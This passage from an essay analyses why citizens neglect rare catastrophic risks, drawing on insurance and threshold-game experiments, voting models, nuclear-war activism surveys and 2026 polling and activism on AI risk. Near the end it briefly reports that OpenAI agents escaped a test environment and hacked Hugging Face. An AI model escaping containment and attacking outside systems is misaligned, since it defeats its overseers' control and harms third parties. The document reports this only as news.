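This is rational ignorance without free riding, and a citizen who wonders about AI faces the same effort to find information. But that effort doesn't explain all of the neglect. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) told people the exact odds and had them bid real money to insure against losing 4 dollars. When the chance of loss was higher, average bids were close to the expected loss. At 1 percent, where the expected loss was 4 cents, some people bid nothing and others bid far more than 4 cents.

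In a second experiment, the possible loss was 40 dollars, and McClelland and colleagues found the same split even after 50 rounds of practice. Participants had nothing to search for, so those who bid nothing seem to have treated 1 percent as zero. The expected loss was only 40 cents, which a person may reasonably ignore. But Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, found a similar split with large amounts at stake. When they left the probability vague, making it 1,000 times higher had almost no effect on what people would pay. That amount depended far more on how worried people were than on how likely they thought the loss was.

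Earlier laboratory studies reported in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) found that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. Insuring against the large losses would protect them better, since most people can pay for a small loss out of savings.

So a citizen who ignores AI risk may not be doing so because she has worked out that her influence is tiny. She might ignore the danger even if she could remove it by herself. Other citizens, like the people who overbid, may do the opposite and spend far more time on AI than their influence justifies. In both cases, the size of the expected stake explains little of what people do.

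Stating a risk over a longer period may help people who round small chances down to zero. Kunreuther and Pauly note that a flood with a 1 percent chance each year has more than a one-in-five chance of happening within 25 years, and expect more people to take the second figure seriously. Similarly, a yearly extinction risk of 0.04 percent adds up to about 1 percent over 25 years. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, agree that the longer period could make people more willing to buy flood insurance, but consider it an open question whether the effect lasts.

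Kunreuther and Pauly also recommend selling protection against several dangers in one policy. Most homeowners buy standard policies that cover fire, theft and wind together, even when administrative costs and profits add 30 percent or more to the price. A citizen could similarly donate to an organisation that monitors several kinds of catastrophe, so she would not have to judge each one separately.

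### How barely informed voters can choose well together

Even if each citizen learns almost nothing, the electorate as a whole may choose well. Martinelli (2003), in *Would Rational Voters Acquire Costly Information?*, accepts that individual voters will learn very little but shows that elections can still be better than a coin toss.

In his model, voters choose between two policies without knowing which is better for them. Each voter can make an effort to learn more, which raises her chance of being right from 0.5 to 0.5 + x. Greater accuracy takes more effort, and she stops when learning a little more isn't worth the effort, given her chance of deciding the election. As the electorate grows, that chance shrinks and x falls towards zero. But more people are also voting, so the outcome depends on how quickly x falls as the electorate grows.

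In Martinelli's example, the cost of learning rises with the cube of a voter's accuracy above 50 percent, so it is close to zero for small gains. With 101 voters, each has a 58 percent chance of being right, and the majority is wrong 4.7 percent of the time. With 1,001 voters, each has only a 53 percent chance, but the majority is wrong 2 percent of the time. In the larger group, the better policy gets on average about 32 votes more than half, and chance typically moves the count by about 16, so the worse policy wins only if chance moves the count by at least about twice the typical amount.

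The result depends on what the first bit of learning costs.

| Cost of a little information | How often a large electorate chooses wrongly |
|---|---|
| Rises with the cube of x | Almost never |
| Rises with the square of x | About 26 percent of the time |
| Even the first bit has a real cost | Half the time, because nobody learns anything |

Martinelli thinks the favourable conditions are plausible, because people pick up political information in daily life and need only give it a little attention. This is a better defence of apathetic voters than of apathetic letter-writers, since writing a letter takes real effort from the start. It also applies more easily to a referendum on AI than to an ordinary election, where AI is one of dozens of issues.

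The calculation assumes that voters' mistakes are independent. If all 1,001 voters took their opinion from one commentator who was right 53 percent of the time, the majority would be right only 53 percent of the time.

In *On Political Information and Culture*, the economist Carl Heese finds another difficulty in the model. He supposes that voters lean towards one policy before they learn anything. The good outcome is still possible, but so is a bad one in which the policy they already lean towards nearly always wins, whether or not it is better. If most people vote for that policy without learning more, it wins easily and a single vote is unlikely to matter, so nobody has much reason to learn. If others began to learn, the race could become closer whenever that policy was the worse one, which would give everyone more reason to learn. Making information easier to get may not be enough to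 move voters from the bad outcome to the good one. Heese thinks they also need to expect one another to be informed, and suggests this is one reason campaigns to inform voters have had limited effects.

### AI assistants as a cheap source of information

AI chatbots could make a little information very cheap. According to McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), about half of American adults say they use them. Suppose half an hour with a chatbot raised the citizen's r from 0.55 to 0.65, as nine and a half hours of reading did before. The improvement would cost 15 dollars instead of 285, and the weight she needs to give strangers would fall from 1 in 240 to about 1 in 4,500. A selfish citizen would still gain only a fiftieth of a cent.

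Whether a chatbot would raise r that much depends partly on its accuracy. Before the 2026 midterm elections, researchers asked seven AI services practical questions about voting. According to NPR's account, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9 percent of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten, though their makers, Anthropic and OpenAI, disputed parts of the findings. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which the rate of basic errors reached 48 percent.

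Chatbots did better in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which rated 12,681 factual claims from conversations on 60 issues. On a 100-point accuracy scale, 95.7 percent of the claims scored above 50, ranging from 83.5 to 99.3 percent by issue. That is a lenient standard, but 70 percent of the claims scored 90 or more. Election rules vary by place and change often, which may explain why chatbots handle them worse. A citizen asking how developers test their systems wants facts about general methods, which are widely documented, and about the latest practices, which change quickly, like election rules.

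Accurate facts don't guarantee a good choice of policy. A chatbot could get every fact about an AI bill right and still leave r near 0.5, because the experts themselves disagree about what the bill would do. It could also select true facts that favor one side. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), conversations with models instructed to change British adults' minds about politics were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a fixed AI-written message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that people are less easily persuaded when they know a chatbot is trying to persuade them. The citizen has particular reason to be careful because the company that makes her chatbot may be one she wants to scrutinize.

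Widespread use of the same few chatbots would also undermine Martinelli's result. If 1,001 citizens each had a 65 percent chance of being right and made independent mistakes, the majority would almost never be wrong, but if they all followed the recommendation of one chatbot that was right 65 percent of the time, they would all be wrong 35 percent of the time. A citizen's mistakes would be somewhat more independent of her neighbours' if she asked a chatbot for the best arguments on each side and judged them herself.

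*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that seeking information, writing and working with documents made up 89.5 percent of users' messages in political conversations. Much of this was practical, such as dealing with public institutions, and using AI to express political opinions was much less common. A citizen who wants to write to her legislator can save time by having a chatbot draft the letter, although congressional staff may come to treat AI-written letters like form letters.

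Three Norwegian news organisations planned chatbots to answer readers' questions about the 2025 parliamentary election but shelved the plans, according to *The GenAI Catch-22* (2026). One reason was accuracy, since Norway has many parties and readers ask detailed questions about them. Another was that the newspaper VG found little interest in election chatbots in its user tests. The AI manager at the broadcaster TV2 explained that a chatbot demands more of people than an article does, because they have to think of something to ask.

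## Whether people contribute more when catastrophe is more likely: experiments and earlier hazards

The formula predicts that people will do more about a danger when they think it is more likely, because more is at stake, and when they think their own effort can affect the outcome. It also implies that even a near-certain catastrophe would not justify writing a letter for a selfish citizen of a large country. Researchers have tested parts of this with students who could lose real money, and with people who expected a nuclear war or lived near a damaged reactor.

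### Six players who could lose their savings

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published an experiment in which groups of six students tried to avoid a shared loss. Each student started with 40 euros and paid 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account in each of ten rounds. The group needed 120 euros by the end, or 20 from each player if they contributed equally. If it reached the target, the players kept whatever they had not paid in. If it fell short, they risked losing that money too. The probability of losing it was 90, 50 or 10 percent, and the players knew which from the start.

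| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Each player's money if all give 20 euros | Average money if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 20 euros | 4 euros | 5 of 10 |
| 50 percent | 20 euros | 20 euros | 1 of 10 |
| 10 percent | 20 euros | 36 euros | 0 of 10 |

People responded to the probability, but changing it also changed whether the target was worth reaching. At 10 percent, the risk costs a player 4 euros on average and her share of the target costs 20, so the groups were better off missing it. Their behaviour therefore doesn't show that people ignore a 10 percent risk of something terrible. The behaviour of the 50 percent groups is harder to explain, because a cautious player should prefer a certain 20 euros to an even chance of 40 or nothing. At 90 percent, half the groups missed the target, mostly by a little, although every member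 would have been better off reaching it.

A player's calculation depends on what she expects the other five to give. Suppose the risk is 90 percent and she is choosing between giving 20 euros and giving nothing.

- If her 20 euros decide the result, she ends with 20 euros instead of 4 on average, a gain of 16.
- If the group would fail anyway, giving costs her only 2 euros on average, since she would probably have lost the money.
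- If the group would succeed without her, giving costs her the full 20.

At 90 percent, even if she is sure the others can't reach the target alone, she should give only if her chance of deciding the result is above one in nine. At 50 percent, deciding the result gains her nothing on average, and at 10 percent it costs her 16 euros. So a higher p made it worth giving only because she also had a good chance of deciding the result. She could easily believe she had that chance, because there were only five other players and she could follow their payments from round to round.

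### When nobody knows how much is enough

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, kept the average loss the same and varied how well players could predict the effect of their contributions. They put 400 German students into groups of ten and didn't tell them the game was about climate change. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips for the group at 10 cents each, and ten more at 1 euro each. Every chip paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost 15 euros.

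If all ten players bought 15 chips, each spent 6 euros and the group was safe. A player who bought none while the other nine bought theirs would save 6 euros but lose 15 euros. So a player who expected the others to buy their chips was better off buying 15 too.

In other versions, the loss could be anywhere from 10 to 20 euros, the threshold anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, or both could vary. A spinning wheel determined the uncertain amounts after the players had chosen. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and made a pledge, neither of which was binding.

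| What the players did not know | Average target proposed | Average chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation held up when players were unsure of the size of the loss, but collapsed when they did not know the threshold, because that changed how much a buyer gained from one more chip. When the threshold is known to be 150 and the group has 149, one more chip saves its buyer 15 euros. When the threshold may be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip after the hundredth lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each member, or 20 cents with the 5-cent payment. The ten members together gain 2 euros from a chip that costs 1 euro, but the person who buys it gets back only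 20 cents.

This is the citizen's position on a small scale. Everyone wants the group to act, and the players said so. When only the threshold was unknown, they pledged about 158 chips in total, twice what they bought, and 82 percent of them bought fewer than they had pledged. The stake can't explain the collapse, because it was 15 euros whether or not they knew the threshold.

However, only about 30 percent of players bought nothing, as purely selfish players would have. Slightly more bought only the ten cheap chips, each of which cost 10 cents and brought the group 50 cents. Many people will evidently help others when the sacrifice is small, even if they won't make the larger one that safety requires.

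In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether people stop cooperating to avert catastrophe once their uncertainty about the threshold passes a certain level. Behaviour changed sharply around the predicted level. In the 2012 game, that level would be a range of about 16 chips. If players knew the threshold more precisely than that, each expensive chip would be worth more than 1 euro to its buyer. Citizens facing AI risk are far above any such level of uncertainty, because nobody can say how much testing, regulation or research would be enough.

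### From six players to millions

Laboratory groups are tiny compared with a country. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* used rules much like Milinski's with groups of 3, 7 and 11 people, and raised the target in proportion to group size, so that a fair share was always half of a player's money. The American population is about 30 million times the size of the largest group.

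Suppose a player in Milinski's game expects the others to give 20 euros each on average, with a standard deviation of 2 euros in that average. In a group of six, her own 20 euros have about a 48 percent chance of deciding whether the group reaches its target, and giving them leaves her about 6 euros better off on average than keeping them. If a million players faced the same 90 percent risk, with a target of 20 million euros and the same uncertainty about the average, her 20 euros would be decisive only about one time in 250,000. Giving is worthwhile for her only if that chance is above one in nine, so she does better to keep her money, as does everyone else. They would then end up with 4 euros each on average, when they could have had 20.

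The citizen needs less influence to break even than a player does, because she only has to remove one part in 333 of the risk. But she can expect to remove far less than that, and she lacks information that helped the students. They knew the exact probability, learned within the hour how the game had ended, and in Milinski's version saw one another's payments. The experiments therefore support the claim that people respond to the stake when their influence is large, but they are poor evidence that a higher stake would move people whose influence is close to zero.

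Field evidence from larger groups is scarcer, but some of it suggests that people notice how much others are doing. *Political Activists as Free-Riders* describes an experiment with a major European party during a national election. The researchers truthfully told some canvassers how many of their peers intended to canvass. Those who had underestimated this number planned to do less after hearing it, and then did less. This is how free riders behave, and it is the opposite of what Roemer expects of people who cooperate once they trust that others will. However, the supporters' motives varied a good deal, and people who canvass for a party are already unusual.

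### What separated worry about nuclear war from action

During the Cold War, many Americans thought the chance of nuclear war was far higher than 1 percent. *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than 50 studies. On average, people surveyed in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. About 70 percent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor. Fiske concludes that people were in effect saying they had about a one in three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, that chance amounts to an expected loss of more than 3 million dollars per person.

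Fiske summarizes their response as "Most people do nothing." They didn't write to their representatives, join or fund organisations, or even sign petitions. Yet 77 percent supported a freeze on nuclear weapons by both sides, so contentment with the arms race doesn't explain their inaction. They also didn't worry much, although they reported fear when an interviewer asked. She points out that the inaction seems less strange given that most people rarely do anything political beyond voting.

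The Chicago estimate came from a 1983 study by the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw, which also looked at the few people who did act. Some were antinuclear activists, and others were survivalists, who built shelters and stored food. According to Fiske, both groups thought nuclear war relatively likely but differed in what they thought a person could do about it.

| | Can people prevent nuclear war? | Can a person survive it? | What they did |
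|---|---|---|---|
| Antinuclear activists | Yes | No | Political action |
| Survivalists | No | Yes | Shelters and supplies |

This pattern fits the formula well. Both groups thought p was high, and each put its effort where it thought it had some influence. Survivalists also reported little worry, while many people who admitted to fear did nothing, so worry doesn't seem to be what makes people act on a belief about danger.

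Other studies in Fiske's review also found that activists believe unusually strongly that citizens can affect what governments do. People who thought a nuclear war would be both terrible and likely were also more inclined to say they would get involved. But most of these studies compared people at a single point in time, and someone who has campaigned for years has an obvious motive to believe that campaigning works.

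*Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* describes a University of Connecticut experiment in which arousing fear increased activism among women but reduced it among men. People's intentions to act depended directly on whether they denied the danger and whether they felt they had power over political events. The drop among men suggests that higher perceived stakes aren't enough on their own to increase activism.

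### Surveys that measure stake and influence separately

Political scientists have tried to estimate how much each factor contributes. In their "collective interest" model, people join a protest when they are unhappy with what the government provides, think the group can succeed, and think their own participation helps. The model has the same structure as the citizen's formula, except that it uses the influence people believe they have.

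Finkel, Muller and Opp (1989), in *Personal Influence, Collective Rationality, and Mass Political Action*, tested two explanations for why people protest, using a national sample of West Germans and samples from two communities where protest was common. The first is that people take part because they think they personally make a difference, and the data supported this for both legal and illegal protest. The second is that people reason, much as Roemer's Kantians do, that a group succeeds only if everyone does their share. The data supported this explanation only for legal protest.

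A survey taken at one time can't show whether a sense of influence leads to protest or results from it. Finkel and Muller (1998), in *Rational choice and the dynamics of collective political action*, addressed this by interviewing 377 West German adults in the winter of 1987–88 and again two years later. They used the first answers to predict how many of 13 activities, from signing a petition to occupying a building, each person took part in between the interviews. Two of the five issues in their measure of dissatisfaction, nuclear power and the deployment of missiles, concerned nuclear dangers. The others were unemployment, inequality and pollution.

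Dissatisfaction, the group's expected success and perceived personal influence each weakly predicted later protest. A person who was one standard deviation higher on any of them scored about 0.10 to 0.13 standard deviations higher on protest. The model, which also included past protest and several costs, explained about a fifth of the differences in protest between people. Past protest was the best single predictor. Believing that everyone must contribute did not predict protest in this survey.

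In Finkel and Muller's comparison of motives, an index combining the collective interest measures had an effect of 0.16 on participation. The burdens of protesting, which included time, trouble with the police and the danger of getting hurt, lowered participation by 0.12. A combined measure of private rewards, such as enjoying politics or standing up for one's beliefs, had an effect of only 0.02. That fits poorly with Riker and Ordeshook's explanation of voting, which relies mainly on a private sense of duty, though protest takes more effort than voting and may attract people for different reasons.

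The second interview showed that people who had protested before 1987 later thought more highly of their own influence and their group's. So the sense of influence that seems to cause activism is partly a result of it, and an organiser who gets someone to a first meeting may raise that person's sense of influence without having to argue for it.

In 2002 the political scientist Mark Lubell extended the model to environmental activism. Later surveys about global warming found that people were more likely to support government action and to change their own behaviour if they perceived more risk or felt more able to make a difference. Dissatisfaction with the government, which mattered to the German protesters, did not explain activism against air pollution.

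Perceived stake matters in these surveys, which a strict defender of apathy would not expect in a population of millions. But perceived influence matters too, and respondents almost certainly overestimate it. The Germans rated their influence on a five-point scale, and hardly anyone who chose a four can have meant one chance in 100 million. The results describe how people decide to act, but don't show whether they would still act if they knew how little one person can change.

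### Another explanation: catastrophes too rare to learn from

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener thinks that people neglect rare catastrophes for reasons other than their lack of influence. In the "tragedy of the commons", each person gains by overusing a shared resource, such as a fishery, until it is ruined. Communities can learn from this and start to cooperate. Wiener's 2016 article *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* concerns disasters so rare that nobody can learn from experience.

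*The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary of a lecture by Wiener, gives three reasons why people neglect unprecedented catastrophes. People judge dangers by how easily examples come to mind, and these have none. They grow numb as the number of victims rises. The threat of punishment also deters too little, presumably because nobody would be left to sue a company that had destroyed everything. Wiener infers that experts will worry more than the public about such risks, whereas the public often worries more than experts about dangers it has seen.

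Wiener's explanation suggests that a person who can picture the catastrophe clearly would do more. If rational apathy is correct, she would still do nothing unless she thought she could affect the outcome.

The November 1983 broadcast of *The Day After*, an American television drama about the aftermath of a nuclear war, was something close to a test. Dozens of research teams studied its effects. Fiske reports that people thought about nuclear war more often afterwards and had bleaker expectations of food, medical care and their own survival. Their estimates of how likely a war was did not change, and neither did their policy preferences or their sense of political influence. They didn't flood Congress or the White House with letters. Rational apathy predicts this lack of political action, because the film made the catastrophe easier to imagine without giving anyone more power over it.

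Some evidence also supports Wiener's explanation. More people contacted antinuclear groups after the broadcast, mainly to ask for information. Activists also tend to have more concrete images of nuclear war than other people, such as burning buildings and screaming survivors, although they may have got those images from campaigning. The broadcast's effect on people's thoughts faded within several weeks, and watching a drama for one evening is a weak substitute for experience.

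In March 1979, an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania led more than 150,000 nearby residents to leave their homes temporarily. The sociologists Edward Walsh and Rex Warland studied who joined the dispute over restarting the plant. Only 5 percent of residents were undecided, according to *Social Movement Involvement in the Wake of a Nuclear Accident* (2021), a reader's notes on their 1983 article. But 87 percent of the restart's opponents and 98 percent of its supporters were free riders, meaning that they shared the goal of activists on their side but belonged to no organised group.

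These residents had lived through an accident, and most of them still left the work to others. That is evidence against lack of experience being the main cause of inaction. But 13 percent of opponents did join, in an area that had no prominent antinuclear movement before the accident, so experience seems to have mobilised a minority. The activists also had more liberal views and had been more involved in politics beforehand, so the accident did not affect everyone in the same way.

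The free riders' reasons don't fully fit Olson's theory either. Only about a quarter had the self-interested motive he described. A slightly larger share didn't know there were active groups to join. Rational ignorance could explain this, since someone who expects to change nothing has no reason to look for a group. But if the groups had just failed to reach these people, a home visit might have been enough to recruit them.

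Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra's (2009) study of disaster spending doesn't support either side as clearly. They compared federal spending with presidential votes in American counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about 15 dollars of later damage. These people were voting anyway, so the trouble of going to the polls can't explain the difference. A voter notices relief without trying, but learning whether a flood barrier works takes more effort than her single vote justifies. Wiener would point out that a flood that never happened also leaves her nothing to remember. Under either explanation, politicians have little electoral reason to prevent disasters, and with extinction they couldn't win votes through relief either.

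The threshold game more clearly separates two explanations for neglect, low influence and failure of imagination. The players understood the loss, knew it was coming and had discussed how to avoid it, but cooperation still collapsed when each person's effect became small. So low influence is enough to produce neglect even when people can picture the loss. The insurance studies show that many people ignore a small risk even when they could protect themselves without anyone's help, so neither explanation covers both results.

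Feeling powerless may also make people pay less attention to a danger. Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesn't Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear War*, trace the general inaction to a sense that individual action doesn't matter, and add that this sense can stop people from telling real threats from false ones. Someone whose efforts never seem to change anything gets no benefit from judging a danger correctly, so she may stop paying attention to it. She would then seem unable to imagine the catastrophe, although her lack of influence came first. Fuld and Nevin conclude that teaching people about the danger is unlikely to work unless it also makes them feel they can do something.

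Telling people that they are influential may not be enough to make them feel influential. After activists had put a nuclear freeze on the 1982 ballot in Michigan, researchers wrote to people who had signed or circulated the petition and asked them to buy bumper stickers supporting the freeze. The researchers told some recipients that they could do a lot to bring about a freeze and others that they could do little, but this made no significant difference to the response. The recipients had all already acted for the cause, so they may have decided how much influence they had long before the letter arrived.

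## What the public has done about AI risk in 2025 and 2026

Surveys from the Cold War found that Americans feared nuclear war and mostly did nothing about it. Many now say they fear AI. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports that 73 percent of respondents to a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That much concern should produce a good deal of action if people respond mainly to the size of the stake, but most of these people should do nothing if their influence over the outcome matters more.

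### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast or is regulated too little. In an October AP-NORC poll, reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent said development was too fast. The same month, researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed 2,980 people, and 76 percent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. According to *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), 86 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans held this view, as did 73 percent of people who use AI every day.

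Public opinion was similar before warnings of extinction made headlines in September. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports an earlier survey in which 65 percent said the government had done too little, 11 points below the USC figure. More people may have come to hold this view since then, but different pollsters ran the two surveys, and differences in wording could explain some of the gap.

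A person's level of concern about extinction doesn't show how likely they think it is. One person may be very concerned about a 1 percent chance, while another is only somewhat concerned about a 20 percent chance. The Cold War surveys asked people how likely a nuclear war was, so Fiske could work out roughly what they thought they stood to lose. The 73 percent figure doesn't allow that calculation because it measures only concern.

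Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* reports that 78.4 percent of 1,000 American adults surveyed in May 2026 felt they had little or no say in how companies and government develop and regulate AI. If this figure and Quinnipiac's 73 percent are both accurate, at least 51 percent of Americans are worried about human survival and also feel they have little or no say. Rational apathy predicts that such people will do nothing. However, respondents may have been complaining about how the country makes decisions, rather than estimating what one letter would achieve.

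Answering a poll takes a moment and doesn't commit anyone to act. These figures don't measure how many people wrote to a legislator, gave money or changed their vote because of AI. Neblo estimates that about one in seven Americans contacts a member of Congress each year on any subject, so the share who do so about AI must be smaller.

### AI as an election issue

Someone who is going to vote anyway needs little more than the time to compare the candidates to take AI into account, but she also has other issues to consider. In January 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year.

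The size of the stake alone doesn't easily explain this ranking. A candidate who would remove a tenth of a 1 percent risk is worth $10,000 to each voter. An extra three percentage points of inflation would cost a household that spends $60,000 a year about $1,800 in the first year. A voter who believed those numbers would put AI well above most of the list, unless she thought the candidates would handle it the same way. Voters may also never have compared the two sums, as Caplan's theory predicts.

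Congressional staff did not expect AI to decide many votes either. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staffers in April which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. 6 percent named AI or data centers, while 93 percent named inflation and the cost of living. A legislator who doesn't expect AI to decide any votes has less to fear from ignoring a letter about it. But if Bergan is right that a few calls have a large effect on neglected subjects, a letter sent while AI was still a minor issue may have had more influence.

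Voters seem more concerned about AI when asked about it by itself. Harbath, in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, reports that 81 percent call it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But people can call any number of plans important, and someone who cares only about jobs would also have said yes. The ranking of 39 issues is the better guide to how people vote because it compares AI with other issues. All of these figures predate the November midterms, so they can't show whether AI changed anyone's vote.

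### Which warnings people say would move them

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI would make people most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk, meaning human extinction.

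The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Each person typically saw a message three or four times, alongside different messages. A message picked as most and least compelling equally often scores about zero. This method is easier for people than ranking all 18 messages, and it stops them from rating everything highly.

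Jobs scored highest and children second. Weapons of mass destruction scored moderately well, and existential risk scored lowest. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The ranking is relative, because every question produces one winner and one loser however strong or weak the messages are. If a message about jobs would lead 3 readers in 1,000 to write to a legislator and a message about extinction would lead 2 in 1,000, the jobs message would win, just as it would if the figures were 30 percent and 20 percent. A campaigner therefore can't use the scores to predict whether many readers will write or almost none.

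A message with a low average rating can also have a strong effect on a few people. If 98 percent of people found the extinction message the least compelling, it could still prompt the other 2 percent to start writing letters. If the message about jobs appealed to everyone but moved nobody to write, the extinction message would come last in the test and produce all the letters. Trippenbach and colleagues observe that people already working on AI safety respond unusually well to warnings about death. A movement needs only a small minority of the public to respond the same way.

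The researchers have a professional interest in the subject. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI, and their coauthors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All of them treat extinction as a real danger, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction theme to do badly. But Seismic already favored jobs and relationships as themes because of its June 2025 survey of five countries, and the paper presents the message test as confirmation. A direct test would be to send different messages to randomly chosen people and count how many in each group wrote to a legislator.

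The results may still fit the stake account, even though extinction is the largest loss on the list and came last, because people may think it improbable. Suppose someone sees a 20 percent chance of losing her job to AI, which would cost her 50,000 dollars. Her expected loss is 10,000 dollars, the same as from a 0.1 percent chance of death if her life is valued at 10 million dollars. If she thinks extinction is less than 0.1 percent likely, she has more at stake in her job, and ranking job loss above extinction is consistent with the formula.

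The test is even less informative about influence, because it did not vary how much a person could achieve by acting. In the focus groups, participants cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Retraining is sensible for a self-interested person, who has far more control over her own career than over national policy. The highest-scoring theme may therefore lead people to retrain rather than contact their legislators.

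Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score for extinction by saying that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential processes grow, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The third explanation is close to Wiener's account of why people neglect unprecedented disasters. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred all three from other fields and that nobody has tested them directly for AI. The moderate score for weapons of mass destruction suggests that people will engage with a risk of mass death when they can picture the cause.

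Internet searches give some evidence of what people do unprompted. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after experts issued a much-publicized statement in 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. Those stories gave readers a clear picture of somebody being harmed, though they hardly changed the average adult's own risk and gave nobody more power over AI companies. However, a search takes only a few seconds, and the researchers who analyzed the searches warn that search patterns are a poor guide to lasting involvement.

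Their proposed strategy would not depend on people fearing extinction. Parents angry about chatbots might win compulsory safety tests, independent audits and liability rules, which could later help prevent a catastrophe. The researchers admit that such a campaign might achieve no more than age limits for chatbots, which would do little about larger risks.

### What followed Jacob Coxon's warning

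Ten months after that paper appeared, on 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Coxon had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and had resigned from Anthropic. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the post had over 150 million views within two days. Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, reposted it in agreement and gave his estimate of more than 10 percent.

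Coxon's message was less abstract than many earlier warnings. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he compared AI development to the film *Terminator*, which most people can picture. He also had authority because he had helped build the systems he was describing.

*Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up within days to PauseAI UK, which wants governments to stop companies from developing the next generation of AI. Only two people had attended the group's first protest in 2023. This is the best evidence so far that talk of extinction can mobilize people.

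However, if signing up takes half a minute, it costs someone whose time is worth 30 dollars an hour only about 25 cents. A purely selfish person still wouldn't find it worthwhile, since they would gain only a cent if the risk were 10 percent and signing up had an influence of 1 in 100 million. So the people who signed up cared about others, felt a duty, wanted to express a view or greatly overestimated how much influence their signatures had.

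A tenfold rise in the perceived risk matters more to an altruist. If a four-hour march takes $120 worth of her time and gives her the same influence, she should go at a 1 percent risk if she gives each American at least 1/2,800 of the weight she gives herself, while at a 10 percent risk 1/28,000 is enough. This version of the stake account predicts a sudden rise in support after a frightening and credible warning.

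But other things had changed besides the warning. AI agents from OpenAI had recently escaped a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face, which gave people a concrete example of AI out of control. Forlini also points to growing anxiety about jobs and data centers. Foot credits the rise in sign-ups to the hacking stories and the extinction warnings together.

People also had new reasons to think they could influence the outcome. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a campaign page for a protest in October, lists several. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill on 3 September to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Senator Chris Murphy wrote the day after Coxon's post that the problem could easily be solved. Within another week, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also spoke publicly, one calling for slower progress and the other warning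 about losing control of the future to AI. By mid-September, citizens writing to their senators could support an existing bill instead of having to raise an unfamiliar subject, as they would have in August.

The page also made it easier to take part by providing a petition to sign and offering to tell people where the nearest protest would be. The publicity let people see that others were joining, which builds the trust that Roemer thinks most cooperation depends on. Fear, perceived influence, ease and trust all rose in the same few weeks, so we can't tell from the surge in sign-ups how much each contributed.

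Forlini complained mainly that Coxon's post gave the public nothing to do. It named no project to shut down and no law to pass, and she thought it more likely to cause anxiety than change. A friend of hers who covers the arts asked what she thought about the coming AI apocalypse "and what to do about it". The second part of that question is about influence, which Fuld and Nevin thought any warning has to address. Tens of thousands of people had found at least one answer, which was to join PauseAI UK.

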